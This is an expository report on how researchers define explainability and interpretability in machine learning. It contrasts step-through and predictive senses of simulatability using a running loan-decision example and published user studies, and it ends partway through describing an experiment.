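# Competing definitions of explainability in machine learning

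## What needs explaining in a machine learning model, and to whom

Explainability in machine learning is the degree to which people can understand a model or its outputs. Many researchers call the same thing interpretability, and the field is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) trace interest in explainability back to the 1990s, or to the 1970s if expert systems are included, and describe the recent surge of work as a renaissance.

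In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) attributes the demand for explanations to a mismatch between how models are scored and what people care about. Developers usually score a model by how well its predictions match known answers. But a model that picks job candidates, for example, should also be ethical and legal, and nobody knows how to express those requirements as a number to maximise, so people ask to see the reasons for its choices.

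Researchers broadly agree that some models should be explainable, but they disagree about whether explainability requires a person to be able to work through the model by hand, to be able to predict what it will do, to have the right kind of mental picture of it, or simply to understand it.

### Three kinds of trained model

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a trained model as a function f that turns an input x into a prediction, given parameters θ. The parameters are numbers set from past data during training. After training, the model applies the same f and θ to every new case.

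A decision tree is a series of questions about the input, where each answer leads either to another question or to a final output. Suppose a lender has trained one on its past loans, using each applicant's income, years in the current job, and debt ratio (a measure of how heavily the person has already borrowed). The result is this:

1. If the debt ratio exceeds 40%, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if income is at least 30,000, approve.
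3. Otherwise, if the applicant has at least 5 years in the job, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

An applicant might have a debt ratio of 35%, an income of 28,000 and 3 years in her job. Her debt ratio is below 40%, so she gets past rule 1. Her income is below 30,000 and she has been in her job for less than 5 years, so neither rule 2 nor rule 3 approves her. Rule 4 then applies, and the tree refuses the loan. Real trees have the same form. *Decision Trees*, a page in the manual for the programming library scikit-learn, shows one that sorts flowers by whether the petal is wider than 0.80 cm and then by whether it is wider than 1.75 cm.

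A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A linear model for loans might take income in thousands, subtract the debt ratio in percentage points, add two points for every year in the job, and approve anyone who scores zero or more. The same applicant gets 28 − 35 + 6 = −1, so this model also refuses her. An extra thousand of income always adds one point, whatever the other inputs are, whereas in the tree extra income makes no difference for someone with a debt ratio of 41%. Lenders do use linear models. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. He adds that FICO gives interpretability as a reason.

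A neural network also computes weighted sums, but many of them, in layers. Each unit adds up the weighted outputs of the previous layer, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. By the last layer, the network has combined income and debt ratio so many times that no single weight represents either. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) described networks with hundreds of layers and millions of parameters, and large language models have since become far larger.

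### Four things a person may want explained

When the refused applicant asks the lender to explain, she could mean at least four things, and a good answer to one of them can be useless for another.

A rejected loan applicant may want to know why she was turned down. Her income was below 30,000 and she had been in her job for less than five years. Another 2,000 of income or another two years in the job would have got her the loan. Paying off debt would have changed nothing, since her debt ratio already met the requirement. Sokol and Flach point out that this sort of explanation should give people something they can act on, so it is futile to tell an applicant that they would have got the loan had they been ten years younger.

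Or she may want to know about the whole model, all four rules and how they fit together. She couldn't work out from her own refusal that someone earning 90,000 with a debt ratio of 41% gets refused, or that time in the job stops mattering once income reaches 30,000. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, find the same split in the law. American credit statutes require lenders to explain outcomes by sending refused applicants a notice of the reasons. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, on their reading, calls for an explanation of the system's logic.

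A person who has read all four rules can still ask how training produced them, and why the cutoff is 40% rather than 35% or 45%. The lecture notes for James Madison University's *CS 445* describe the usual procedure. Finding the smallest tree that fits the data is computationally intractable, so the algorithm is greedy. It starts with all the training examples in one group, tries every possible cut on every attribute, and keeps the cut that most reduces impurity (how mixed the classes are within each group). It then repeats this within each of the two new groups.

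In the notes' practice exercise, one attribute has the values 1, 2, 3 and 7 for the four positive examples and 6 and 9 for the two negative ones. A cut between 3 and 6 separates three positives from the other positive and the two negatives, and no other single cut does better. But any number between 3 and 6 makes the same division, so the data give no reason to choose 4 over 5. The lender's 40% cutoff could have arisen in the same way if no past borrower had a ratio between 38% and 42% and the software chose the midpoint. The algorithm also can't explain the choices people made before it ran, such as which attributes to record and which past loans to include. Selbst and Barocas argue that understanding why the rules are what they are requires looking at how the model was developed as well as at the model itself.

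Finally, she may want to know whether the rule makes sense in the world, that is, whether people who stay in a job for five years are in fact more likely to repay a loan, and whether that will remain true. She can't learn this from the model alone, however clearly she can read it. Caruana and colleagues described the standard cautionary example in 2015, and Lipton retells it. A medical model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia gave patients who also had asthma a *lower* risk. The pattern was in the data because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and more of them had survived. Had doctors used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would have lost the treatment that had made them look safe. One could explain the prediction, the model and the training correctly, and the rule would still be unsafe to use for triage.

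A milder version of the problem occurs in lending. Lipton observes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while keeping their spending constant, which doesn't make them any more able to repay.

Selbst and Barocas name the two difficulties in understanding models that people most often confuse. A model is inscrutable when its rules are too numerous, complex and entangled for anyone to take in, and nonintuitive when its rules are clear but no one can give a sensible reason for them. As an example of a nonintuitive rule, they quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat at breakfast. Simplifying a model helps with inscrutability but may do nothing to explain a rule like this.

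### Who is asking

The person (or program) who receives an explanation is the explainee, and different explainees tend to want different things from the list above. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that one shouldn't ask whether a system is interpretable without asking to whom. They distinguish six roles and work through them for a loan application:

| Role | In the loan case | What they are likely to want |
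|---|---|---|
| Creators | The developers of the model | To understand it well enough to improve it |
| Operators | Staff who deal with applicants | To enter the right data and pass on the result |
| Executors | Senior staff who set lending policy | To be sure the decisions are good ones |
| Decision-subjects | The applicant | To know why, and to challenge or change the outcome |
| Data-subjects | Past applicants whose records trained the model | To know how the model uses their data |
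| Examiners | Regulators or an ombudsman | To check the system against the rules |

The interests of applicants and lenders can conflict. An applicant who knows the exact thresholds can arrange her affairs to meet them, so a lender may prefer to say less. Developers also ask different kinds of questions than applicants do. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) contrasts the builder's question, "Is the system working as intended?", with the subject's, "Am I being treated fairly?"

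The same explanation can also work for one person and mislead another. Sokol and Flach cite a 2022 study by Bell and colleagues in which lay people who saw a drawing of a decision tree assumed that the attribute at the top was the most important. Someone who read the loan tree this way would conclude that the applicant's problem was her debt, although that was the one test she passed. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues include the audience in their definition of explainability. They say that even a linear model may need charts or other aids before non-experts can follow it.

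### Transparent models, black boxes and post-hoc explanation

A model is transparent if its inner workings are open to inspection, whether or not anyone understands them. The loan tree is transparent if the lender publishes it, and would still be if it had ten thousand questions. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, however, reserve the word for models that people can understand without further help.

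A black box is a model whose workings are hidden or too complex to follow, so people can study only its inputs and outputs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, separates these two causes, which are independent. If the lender keeps its four rules as a trade secret, they are a black box to the applicant, even though they are simple enough for her to understand. A neural network with published weights is still a black box in practice because it is too complex to follow. On these definitions, a model can be both transparent and a black box. Sokol and Flach prefer to speak of a spectrum, on which a model's place depends partly on who is looking.

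When a model is too complex to read, people usually turn to post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour produced after training, often by a separate method. Lipton lists several kinds. If the lender used a neural network, a second program could write a sentence justifying each refusal. Another method could fit a small linear model to the network's decisions on applicants similar to this one and report the weights. A third could find the past applicants whom the network treats as most similar to her. For images, a common choice is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture where a change would most affect the output. Post-hoc explanation is attractive because the lender can keep its most accurate model.

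An explanation of a model may be untrue. Rudin argues that it must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the original model perfectly could replace it. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases. Even when an explanation predicts the same outputs, it can misstate the reasons for them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in American data. A second model that used race could reproduce most of the predictions, but as an explanation it would give race as the reason for a defendant's prediction, when the original model had never used race. Such an explanation lacks faithfulness, which is the extent to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output.

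### A word with no agreed meaning

By 2016 researchers were freely describing their models as interpretable, usually without saying what they meant. After reviewing the literature, Lipton concluded that the term was ill-defined and the claims only appeared scientific, rejecting the alternative that everyone agreed on a definition but nobody had written it down. Papers gave different and sometimes conflicting motives for wanting interpretability, and the properties that were supposed to confer it had little in common.

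Many definitions have appeared since, but they have settled little. Sokol and Flach list 17 terms in common use, including intelligibility, comprehensibility, explicability and understandability, and complain that authors often define one term by using another. Their examples include "something is explainable when we can interpret it" and "interpretability is making sense of ML models". In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give a widely quoted definition, the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". This too relies on the word "explain", and they acknowledge that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive.

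Some authors distinguish interpretability from explainability, but they define the distinction differently. For Rudin, an interpretable model is one whose form people can follow directly, while "explaining" is what others do when they use a second model to account for a black box. Gambhir and colleagues, writing for physicists, use interpretability for understanding a model's structure and explainability for connecting that structure to what scientists already know about the subject. The loan tree is interpretable in both senses, and in Rudin's usage it needs no explanation. It isn't yet explainable in Gambhir and colleagues' sense, because nobody has connected the 40% threshold to anything known about why borrowers default.

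Practitioners also disagree about whether "interpretable" and "explainable" mean the same thing. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language software, and seven of them said the two words were interchangeable. The sample is small, but the published literature is similarly divided. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds some authors who think interpretable models are explainable by default, some who think explainable models are interpretable, and some who make no distinction.

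From here on, this report uses "explainability" for both words, purely as a convention, and keeps "interpretability" only where an author's wording or argument requires it. Lipton advised anyone who claims that a model is interpretable to first choose a specific definition. The strictest definition in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* is simulatability, which means that a person could work through a model, such as the loan tree, by hand.

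## Simulatability as working through the model by hand

Lipton defines a simulatable model as one that is transparent in the strictest sense, meaning that a person can "contemplate the entire model at once". To understand it fully, he adds, a person should be able to take the input and the parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". He offers stepping through as an example of what contemplating the whole model requires, but some models allow a person to do only one of these. Later researchers also use "simulatability" to mean a person's ability to predict a model's output, so it helps to call Lipton's version the step-through sense.

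The loan tree passes easily. Its three questions and four outcomes fit on an index card, and the applicant's refusal took three comparisons.

Stepping through a neural network is more tedious. Suppose the lender had trained a very small one, with two inputs (income in thousands and debt ratio in percentage points), one output, and three hidden units between them. Each hidden unit has a weight for each input and a constant to add. The output has a weight for each hidden unit and its own constant. That makes 6 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 13 parameters. A hidden unit whose sum is negative passes on zero. With an income of 28 and a debt ratio of 35, the calculation might go like this:

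1. Unit A: 0.5 × 28 − 0.4 × 35 + 2 = 2.
2. Unit B: −0.2 × 28 + 0.3 × 35 − 1 = 3.9.
3. Unit C: 0.1 × 28 − 0.2 × 35 + 3 = −1.2, which becomes 0.
4. Output: 1.5 × 2 − 1 × 3.9 + 2 × 0 + 0.4 = −0.5, which is below zero, so the network refuses the loan.

A person can do the 9 multiplications, 9 additions or subtractions and 4 comparisons with zero on paper in a few minutes. This network is therefore simulatable in the step-through sense, even though it would be hard to say what unit B stands for.

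### The size of a model and the work of one prediction

Lipton suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the model's total size and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction. He had decision trees in mind, because a tree can grow much faster than the path a prediction follows through it. A full binary tree in which every path passes through d yes-or-no questions has 2^(d+1) − 1 nodes, counting both questions and outcomes. Each extra level of questions roughly doubles the size of the tree but adds only one comparison to a prediction.

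At depth 20, the tree has 2,097,151 nodes. Printed at fifty nodes a page, it would fill about 42,000 pages, too many for anyone to contemplate at once. But a person with the pages in order could trace one applicant's path in 20 comparisons.

| Model | Size | Work for one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The loan tree | 7 nodes | At most 3 comparisons |
| The small network above | 13 parameters | 22 operations |
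| Full binary tree of depth 20 | 2,097,151 nodes | 20 comparisons |
| Language model with 8 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | Roughly 16 billion operations per token |

A language model produces text one token at a time, and a token is a word or a piece of one. Each parameter typically takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives the 16 billion operations. At one operation a second, a person would need about 500 years to work out a single token. The choice of subtype makes no difference for a model like this.

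A model can also be easy to take in but slow to run by hand. A forecast of an animal population might start with this year's figure x, as a share of the maximum, compute 3.9 × x × (1 − x), and apply the same formula to each result for a million generations. The model fits on one line, but the forecast takes three million operations, or about five weeks at one a second.

A forum post titled *operationalizing interpretability* raises a harder case, k-nearest neighbours. This method stores all its training examples and classifies a new case by a vote among the k stored examples most similar to it. According to the post, the model's parameters are the entire dataset, perhaps millions of points, although a person could seemingly carry out the procedure. The procedure is easy to describe, but unless someone has sorted the examples in a helpful way, finding the nearest neighbours means comparing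 the new case with every one of them. With a million past applicants and three inputs, this takes roughly nine million operations. A person can grasp the method, but not the whole model or every calculation behind a prediction.

### Decomposability and algorithmic transparency

Simulatability applies to the model as a whole. Lipton describes two other forms of transparency, one for the model's parts and one for the way it learned.

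A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A question in a medical decision tree might correspond to the description "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a weight in a linear model might represent how strongly an input is associated with the outcome. Lipton warns against trusting such explanations too readily. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination could be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. If older people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to catch flu, a model that leaves out age can make the vaccine look harmful.

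Algorithmic transparency is about training. For linear models, researchers understand the shape of the error surface (how the error changes as the weights change) and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen data. They have no such guarantee for deep neural networks. Lipton says the training procedures for these networks work very well, but "we don't understand how they work", and nobody can guarantee in advance that they will work on a new problem.

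Applied to some simple models, the three forms give different verdicts:

| Model | Simulatable | Decomposable | Algorithmically transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model with 3 named inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear model with 3 inputs labelled only x, y and z | Yes | No | Yes |
| Linear model with 100,000 named inputs | No | Yes | Yes |
| The 13-parameter network | Yes | Only its inputs | No |

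*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) uses Lipton's three terms but calls a model algorithmically transparent if the mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. It includes k-nearest neighbours in this category because the stored cases fully determine each prediction. Lipton used the term to describe how training arrives at a model, and k-nearest neighbours involves almost no training.

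### No family of models is interpretable as such

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton argues that no family of models is intrinsically simulatable. He had already questioned the common claim that linear models and decision trees are interpretable and neural networks aren't. In *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), an article for the data science website KDnuggets, he asked whether deep networks are uninterpretable in any way that logistic regression is not.

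He thinks people's answers about what counts as a "reasonable time" could differ by several orders of magnitude at most, because human capacities are limited. Models vary in size by far more than that, so wherever one puts the limit, some linear models, rule lists and trees will be beyond it and some neural networks within it. The linear model with 100,000 inputs takes about 200,000 operations per prediction, which is more than two days' work at one operation a second, while the 13-parameter network takes 22 operations.

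One could object that people deploy short decision trees but not networks with 13 parameters. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) notes that even networks with a few dozen units can have far too many parameters for a person to step through easily. A network with 10 inputs, two layers of 20 units and one output already has 661 parameters and needs about 1,300 operations. A model's family is therefore a decent clue to how hard the model will be to work through, although the difficulty comes from its size. Simple families can also lose their advantage when they need to be as accurate as more complex ones. Lipton cites his own work with Kale and Wetzel on medical records, in which linear models could approach the performance of recurrent neural networks (a type suited to sequences) only by losing decomposability.

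Lipton also says that humans have none of these forms of transparency. If a loan officer had refused the applicant, nobody could step through the officer's brain activity, give an intuitive meaning to each part of it, or prove that the officer's training would lead to sound judgement. The officer could give reasons, but those would be a post-hoc explanation, and Lipton notes that people may decide by one process and explain their decisions by another.

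We already trust people whose reasoning we can't simulate, so simulatability can't be a precondition for trusting every decision-maker. Lipton worries that some arguments against black boxes would rule out every model capable of matching human abilities on complex tasks. Simulatability can still be worth asking for, since a lender might reasonably hold software that decides a million cases to a higher standard than one employee.

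### What people manage in practice

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested the step-through sense directly. They asked 1,000 people recruited online to run three models on given inputs: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network with three units per layer. The tree appeared as a flow chart. For the other two, participants worked through the arithmetic line by line on screen, with blanks for the intermediate totals. For each model, they had to say whether the output was yes or no.

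The analysis covered the 930 participants who passed a simple addition check and said they had fully tried. Of these, 717 answered correctly for the decision tree, 592 for the logistic regression and 556 for the neural network. Guessing would have produced about 465 correct answers for each model. If everyone who couldn't complete the calculation guessed, only about 54% of participants worked through the tree, 27% the logistic regression and 20% the network.

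Trees clearly scored highest, but the gap between logistic regression and the neural network was small enough to be due to chance, which fits Lipton's doubts about judging models by family. Slack and colleagues suggest that these two may have scored alike because the screens for them looked so similar.

To run this experiment at all, they had to settle several things that Lipton's definition leaves open.

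Whether a model counts as simulatable depends partly on how much time is considered reasonable. Slack and colleagues report that some participants spent more than 30 minutes on a neural network, and suspect they kept going for fear of losing their pay. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) describes a user study in which people were told to skip any question they couldn't answer in about two minutes. A model that takes ten minutes to work through would pass in the first study and fail in the second. Simulatability also depends on whether people are willing to do the work. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a study in which people used a tree, a decision list or a reduced form of a neural network to help them make decisions. When they were shown the full network afterwards, they consistently said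 they would have given up if they'd had to use it.

No single time limit seems right for every purpose. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence attorney who wants to check that a program calculated a client's risk score correctly. The attorney might be willing to spend an afternoon on this, but a doctor in intensive care couldn't take that long.

It is also unclear which tools the person may use. Slack and colleagues define simulatability as running a model "independently of a computer", but they let participants use a calculator and suggested typing the formula for the last step of the logistic regression into a search engine. Some help seems fair, because few people can hold 22 intermediate results in their heads. But the more help one allows, the fewer models the definition excludes. Someone with a spreadsheet could work through a model with thousands of weights by copying a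 formula down a column. The definition distinguishes between models only if the person does the steps, so a sensible reading allows pen, paper and perhaps a basic calculator, but not tools that carry out many steps at once.

A person can simulate a model without knowing what its inputs mean. Slack and colleagues used synthetic data with inputs named a, b, c and so on, to keep prior knowledge from affecting the results, and their participants could still follow the tree. A person could likewise run the loan tree without knowing what a debt ratio is, as long as they could tell whether one number was bigger than another. This is consistent with Lipton's scheme, which places meaningful inputs under decomposability. But it makes simulatability alone a limited kind of explainability, open to the objection that working through a model isn't the same as understanding it.

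### Limits on depth, sparsity and path length

Running an experiment on every new model would be slow, so researchers usually count something instead, most often the number of parts in the model. A model with few parts is called sparse. Lipton connects simulatability with the claim that sparse linear models are more interpretable than dense ones. Sparse linear models are usually trained with the lasso, which penalises large weights and so pushes many of them to exactly zero. Rudin argues for sparsity on the grounds that people can handle at most about seven things at once, give or take two. Taken literally, that limit means people can contemplate only very small models as a whole. The loan tree, with seven nodes, just about meets it, but the 13-parameter network doesn't.

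Billa and colleagues used limits of this kind in a benchmark of 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They capped ordinary decision trees at a depth of 6, which allows at most 127 nodes, because deeper trees would typically have hundreds or thousands. They compared trees by number of nodes and linear models by number of non-zero weights. The lasso left fewer non-zero weights than ordinary linear regression with no significant loss of accuracy. A method that searches for the best sparse tree produced much smaller trees than the standard algorithm and was only slightly less accurate, but took around a hundred times as long to train.

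These counts work well for comparing one tree with another. Billa and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compare different kinds of model this way and that they don't try to measure interpretability itself. They still assign each method one main form of transparency. They place decision trees under simulatability, along with symbolic regression, which searches for a mathematical formula that fits the data. They place linear models under decomposability, however few inputs those models have. This is hard to reconcile with Lipton's conclusion, since a linear model with three weights is easier to work through than most formulas containing logarithms and cosines.

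In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) measure the work of working through a model by hand rather than its size in nodes. They quote Lipton on stepping through every calculation and argue that, for a tree, the average length of the path from the first question to an outcome counts exactly those steps. Counting all the nodes, they say, could penalise an accurate tree that handles most cases quickly and needs involved logic only for a few outliers.

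An average can hide long paths, though. Suppose a tree decides 95% of loan applications after 2 questions and the other 5% after 52. The average path is 4.5 questions, but an applicant in the 5% who wants to check her refusal must work through all 52.

Wu and colleagues wanted to bring this kind of simplicity to neural networks. Their method, tree regularization, works as follows:

1. During training, fit a decision tree that imitates the network's current yes-or-no predictions.
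2. Measure the tree's average path length.
3. Add a penalty to the network's training objective that grows with this length, so that training favours networks a short tree can imitate.

Path length doesn't change smoothly as the network's weights change, which standard training requires, so they trained a second small network to estimate it.

On a synthetic task, the method gave a score near 0.9 (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) with an average path of 10 questions. Networks trained with standard penalties needed trees with paths of more than 25 to do as well. The researchers treated trees with an average path of up to 25 as small enough to simulate by hand, a much looser limit than a depth of 6. They also showed a clinical expert trees for patients with sepsis. The tree that predicted who would need a ventilator made sense to him because it relied on measures of breathing. The tree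 for deaths in hospital gave some young patients with no organ failure a high risk and others with organ failure a low one, which led the team to ask what the data had left out.

That is a real use for stepping through a model, but the expert stepped through the tree rather than the network. The tree and its network agreed on 81% to 93% of test cases, depending on the task, so a doctor who followed the tree correctly would sometimes get a different answer from the network's. The method provides a simulatable post-hoc explanation and trains the network to make that explanation more accurate, but it does not make the network itself more simulatable.

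Slack and colleagues tested how well one such count, the number of operations a computer performs when it runs the model, predicts what people can do. People took longer as the count rose. They also made more mistakes with trees, but there was no clear trend in accuracy for logistic regression or neural networks. Participants consistently struggled with the largest networks, which led the researchers to suggest a limit of around 100 operations. Their count included operations that a person wouldn't notice, such as fetching a number from memory, so a path through 5 questions came to 17 operations. By the same arithmetic, 20 questions would come to about 62, so the two-million-node tree would fall under the limit. The limit is tentative because only neural networks had counts that high, and people may have struggled because of the type of model rather than the number of operations.

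### A survey measure for formulas

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, used survey answers to work out which features of a formula made it hard, rather than choosing what to count in advance. They generated 1,000 formulas and collected 2,672 answers from 334 respondents, mostly through university departments and social media. Half of the questions were about simulatability. In one, respondents had to choose which of −410, −41, 410 and −20.5 was closest to the output of (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the denominator is about −1, so the answer is −41. The other half of the questions were about decomposability and asked how a formula behaves as one variable changes, for example whether it is always defined.

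They multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' confidence and fitted a linear model to the result:

interpretability = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nested non-arithmetic operations

Size is the total number of variables, constants and operations. Sines, cosines, roots and powers count as non-arithmetic operations, and one is nested when it applies directly to the result of another. Adding a variable to a formula with a plus sign lowers the score by 0.9 points, because it increases the size by two and the number of operations by one. Taking the sine of an existing cosine lowers the score by 8.6 points. A limit on size alone would restrict the extra variable more than the sine, because the variable adds two symbols and the sine adds one.

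The measure is rough because it rests on 73 data points, explains about half of their variation, and mixes answers about simulatability with those about decomposability. The multiple-choice format also departs from Lipton's definition. Someone who notices that the top of the example is about 40 and the bottom is close to −1 can pick −41 without stepping through every calculation, so the survey partly measured how well people could predict the output.

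## Simulatability as predicting what the model will do

Many researchers now call a model "simulatable" if a person or program, given an explanation, can correctly predict the model's output, whether or not they work through the model to do so. The explanation may be the model itself, a sentence, or a few examples, so the person may never see the model's parameters.

In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, published the same year as Lipton's definition, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) called a method interpretable if "a user can correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". The paper presented a method that summarises a large dataset by picking out typical examples (prototypes) and examples that the prototypes fail to represent (criticisms).

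Kim and colleagues tried this out on four people. Each question showed six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and participants had to say which group a new photograph belonged to. They got 87.5% right with prototypes and criticisms, but only 56% with a hundred or more unsorted photographs of each group, which also took them longer. Four people are too few to show much. The pilot also didn't quite test the definition, because the right answer was the animal's actual group, and anyone who could already tell the animals apart could have given it without the method's help.

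A year later, Kim and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed two prediction tasks in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. Researchers often called sparse models interpretable, but Doshi-Velez and Kim asked how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes. Billa and colleagues later faced the same problem when comparing trees with linear models. Counting a model's parts gives no common scale, but researchers can score people's predictions the same way whatever form the explanation takes. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted the tasks to work whether the explanation was the model itself or a post-hoc account of a black box, so researchers could use them on models too large for anyone to step through.

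Doshi-Velez and Kim offered these tasks as tests of explanations. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, treated them as tests of simulatability and wrote that a model is simulatable "when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs". Some writers still combine this predictive sense with the step-through sense. An Alignment Forum post, *How transparency changed over time*, describes early models as simulatable because a person could reproduce the decision process mentally and predict what the model would do with new inputs. For a tree as small as the lender's, a person who can do either of these can do both.

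### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Forward simulation means predicting a model's output on a given input. Suppose a person has the loan tree in front of her and reads about an applicant with a debt ratio of 30%, an income of 26,000 and 6 years in the job. Rule 3 approves this applicant, so the correct prediction is "approve". This prediction would still be correct if the applicant later defaulted, because the aim is to match the model's output rather than the actual outcome.

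Counterfactual simulation means predicting the output on a changed input after seeing the output on the original. The tree refused the applicant with a debt ratio of 35%, an income of 28,000 and 3 years in her job. It would approve her if she earned 31,000, but would still refuse her if she instead cut her debt ratio to 20%.

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's earlier version of the counterfactual task, people must say what would have to change for the model to give a desired output, so the applicant might answer "two more years in the job". Hase and Bansal chose the changes themselves and asked people to predict the result, because creative answers are hard to collect at scale. In the earlier version, an applicant with no idea where the cutoffs are could correctly say that an income of a million would get her the loan. Asking her about 29,500 and then 30,500, as in Hase and Bansal's version, tests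 whether she knows the cutoff, although she has an even chance of guessing each answer.

An explanation can be enough for one task but not the other. An applicant who knows only why she was refused can predict how a pay rise would affect her own application, but she would probably get the forward task wrong for a well-paid neighbour with a debt ratio of 45%.

### Predicting without calculating, and calculating without predicting

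A model can be simulatable in the predictive sense but not in the step-through sense. Suppose a bank's network has millions of parameters and rejects nearly every applicant with a debt ratio above 50%. A broker who has submitted hundreds of applications could reliably predict those rejections without seeing the network's weights.

The reverse is less obvious, because anyone who works through a calculation correctly ends up with the output. But people who can do the calculation may still fail to predict the output if they have to answer quickly, don't have the model in front of them, or don't do the sums. The formula for the animal population, 3.9 × x × (1 − x), takes three operations a round. Starting from 50% of the maximum, it gives 97.5%, 9.5%, 34%, 87% and 44%. A person can calculate these figures on paper in a couple of minutes, but few people could look at the formula and say whether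 the fifth would be high or low.

### Apartment prices with the model in view

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found the same separation with a much more ordinary model, a linear one that helped participants estimate the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online and registered their hypotheses before each one.

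Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, apart from one unusual case, the same predictions from the model. The researchers varied only how they presented the model. It used either two of the facts or all eight, and participants either saw its weights or saw it as a black box. The two-feature model was:

price in dollars = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

An apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet therefore has a predicted price of $1,015,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.0 million. In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then assessed twelve more. For each of these, participants with a model guessed its prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the selling price themselves. A comparison group had no model.

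People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. Those who saw all eight weights did worst. They did worse than people who saw no weights, although the researchers hadn't registered this comparison in advance. The eight-feature model needs 16 operations (8 multiplications and 8 additions or subtractions), compared with 22 for the small loan network. It was easy to simulate in the step-through sense, but its predictions were the hardest of the four to guess. Participants weren't told to do the arithmetic, and presumably few did.

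Participants could predict the small model well, but this didn't help them use it. On the ten ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better on average by copying it. Yet people who could see the two-feature model strayed from its predictions about as far as people with the eight-feature black box did. In the first experiment, those who could see the two-feature model reported slightly more confidence in it but didn't follow it more closely.

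The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a bad prediction. One was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model priced it at about $1.5 million because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the weights corrected the price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American median, gave the same result.

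Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The weights may have overloaded people with numbers, so that they missed the odd layout, or people may have anchored on their own guesses about what the model would predict. Those who could see the weights correctly guessed that the model would predict a high price, and their own estimates stayed near it. Those with a black box tended to assume that the model would adjust for the layout, so they guessed lower. If anchoring was responsible, predicting the model well contributed to the mistake.

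Two further experiments help separate these explanations. When 1,000 new participants priced every apartment themselves before seeing the model, visible weights did no detectable harm. The final experiment, with 800 people, removed the step in which participants guessed the model's prediction. Visible weights still led to smaller corrections, so anchoring on those guesses can't fully explain the effect. The difference essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual layout, which is consistent with people having overlooked it.

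These findings are limited to laypeople, apartment prices and one kind of model. Seeing the weights may well help someone looking for faults. The researchers themselves found their trick apartments by noticing how much a bathroom added to the model's predicted price.

### Which explanation methods help people predict

If a model is usually right, a person can predict its outputs by solving the task. Hase and Bansal trained one neural network to classify excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another to classify people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The networks were right about 81% and 83% of the time. Someone who knew the true answers could therefore have predicted the outputs with the same accuracy while knowing nothing about the networks.

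To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose test items on which the network was right half the time, for positive and negative outputs alike, so a person who always gave the true answer would score 50%. In the counterfactual test, they also made sure an edit had an even chance of changing the output, so people couldn't do well by repeating the network's original answer.

They tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 responses. The forward test went like this:

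1. Study 16 examples with the true answers and the network's outputs.
2. Predict the network's outputs on 16 or 32 new items, without looking back.
3. Study the original 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. Predict the same new items again.

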